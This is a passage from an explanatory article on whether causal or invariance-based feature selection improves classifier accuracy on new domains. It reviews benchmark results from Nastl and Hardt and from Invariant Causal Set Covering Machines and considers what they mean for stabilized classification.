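Stabilized classification doesn't need the accepted subsets to overlap, so it could still be used if their intersection were empty. But it would probably have kept most of the 28 features, because the p-value stayed above 0.5 for the first 17 removals and the larger subsets predicted random held-out fires better. The p-values may be high because the larger subsets are invariant, or because weather, vegetation and altitude already reveal where a fire is, which leaves the test with few comparable fires from different places.

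### Sixteen tasks where all features won

The strongest evidence against choosing features for their stability comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). Nastl and Hardt studied 16 classification tasks with data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains, such as different hospitals, schools or racial groups. They trained classifiers on some domains and tested them on another.

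For each task, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, drawing on published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature "causal" if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A broader "arguably causal" group also includes features that may affect the outcome, even if the outcome may affect them too. In the diabetes task, they classified education and past smoking as causal, and high blood pressure as an effect of diabetes. They classified obesity as only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain.

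The main comparison covered 42,000 models, ranging from boosted decision trees to neural networks. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, both in the training domains and in the new one. Models with the arguably causal features also did better than those with only the causal features in all 16. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

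Causal features didn't make accuracy more stable. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between domains when models used all features than when they used only causal ones. Accuracy fell less with causal features in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the models using them just predicted the more common outcome.

In the eight tasks with enough domains and data, neither IRM nor four related methods that learn from several environments improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features. ICP, which also learns from several environments, returned causes in only one of the six tasks where it was applied.

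Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Almost none did significantly better in the new domain than the full set of features. The few exceptions were all in a task about whether students answer questions correctly, and all left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects the answer, so these exceptions don't favour causal features.

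### Why might all features win?

One explanation is that the new domains weren't different enough. The worst-case theorems concern large changes, such as a test that stops working. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features predicted best in a new domain only when the shift was strong. They don't dispute the theory but doubt that typical tabular data satisfy its assumptions.

The experiments also suggest that using all features is right in one simple case. If the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best classifier for one domain can also be the best for the others. The full set of features is then invariant, so stabilized classification should keep it if the invariance test works.

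Missing causes are another explanation. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) considers data that include only some of the outcome's parents. Predictions from the recorded parents are then less accurate, and they may be unstable, because a change in an unrecorded parent can alter the link between the recorded ones and the outcome. Both problems appear in the three-feature example if neither hospital records exposure. A purely causal classifier then has no parents to use, so it predicts the overall disease rate for everyone and has a loss of 0.693 nats, compared with 0.252 for a classifier that uses both medical tests. Its prediction is also unstable, because the overall rate differs between the hospitals.

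*When Shift Happens* (2025) provides some evidence that hidden common causes are widespread in real tabular benchmarks. In its experiments, adding informative features that aren't causes improved predictions in new settings. Models that learned relationships specific to each environment also tended to be more accurate in both familiar and new settings. These findings help explain why ordinary training did so well, but they don't strengthen the case for the causal classifiers. If hidden causes shift in most real datasets, there may often be no invariant subset of features to find.

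The mechanism that produces the outcome can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which may have improved results in Tennessee but improved them much less in California. If a direct effect varies between places, even the complete set of causes is not invariant.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Nastl and Hardt mention two medical tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods can help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system. The second task resembles the broken rapid test, since a new system may record a patient's condition differently without changing the patient's risk.

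### What does testing for invariance cost?

*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) used invariance tests directly on six of these datasets. Its classifier is a list of up to ten conditions, such as "age above 50", and it predicts "yes" only if a case meets all of them. The algorithm rejects a candidate condition if the share of "yes" outcomes among the cases that would fail it differs significantly between the environments. It stops adding conditions once the remaining cases show no such difference.

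The table compares its test error with that of the same kind of classifier without invariance tests.

| Task | Error without invariance tests | Error with invariance tests |
|---|---|---|
| food stamps | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| income | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| students' answers | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| college completion | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| hospital readmission | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| use of health care | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The invariance tests raised the error by up to eight percentage points and never lowered it. In four of the six tasks, they also led the classifier to use more of the features that Nastl and Hardt considered causal. But Godon and colleagues split the data at random, so the training and test halves contained the same mix of environments. The experiments therefore didn't measure whether the invariance tests reduce error when that mix changes.

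A simulation in the same study shows how quickly useless features can weaken an invariance test. The outcome has two causes and one unstable effect, and the effect predicts it better than the causes do. Each of the two environments has 10,000 cases. ICP relied only on the true causes in 97% of runs with five useless features added, 9% with six, and none with seven. With seven, there are ten yes-or-no features in total, so a test of the full set divides 20,000 cases among 1,024 combinations. Godon and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of statistical power.

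Their own algorithm still used only the true causes in 94% of runs with 200 useless features. It divides the cases one condition at a time, so it doesn't have to compare the environments within every combination of feature values. But its guarantee requires that, apart from some noise, the outcome depends on whether every condition on a list holds. Stabilized classification makes no such assumption, but a similar loss of power would harm it more than it harms ICP.

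### Causes chosen by hand, subsets chosen by tests

Stabilized classification can keep stable effects of the outcome as well as causes, so the poor results for causal features don't apply to it directly. Nastl and Hardt identified effects of the outcome in five tasks, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five.

A researcher who selects causes by hand also has to make the same choice whatever the data look like, because diabetes has the same causes whether the domains are nearly identical or very different. The result of an invariance test depends on how the training domains differ, and if the test detects no differences, stabilized classification can use every feature. However, only a researcher can exclude a feature that never changed in training but might change in the future.

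The ICP results are more relevant because they come from actual invariance tests, but an empty result doesn't show whether any subsets passed. If some did, stabilized classification might still find a good classifier, possibly one that uses all the features. If none did, it would have nothing to average. That could easily happen in datasets with hundreds of thousands of cases, where a test can detect even tiny differences between domains.

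The results for random subsets are a more serious problem for stabilized classification. Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random subsets of the features for each task, and none beat the full set except in the task about students' answers. They could still have missed a good subset. If such a subset had to include certain features and exclude others, ten in total, and each feature had an even chance of being drawn, 500 random subsets would miss it 61% of the time.
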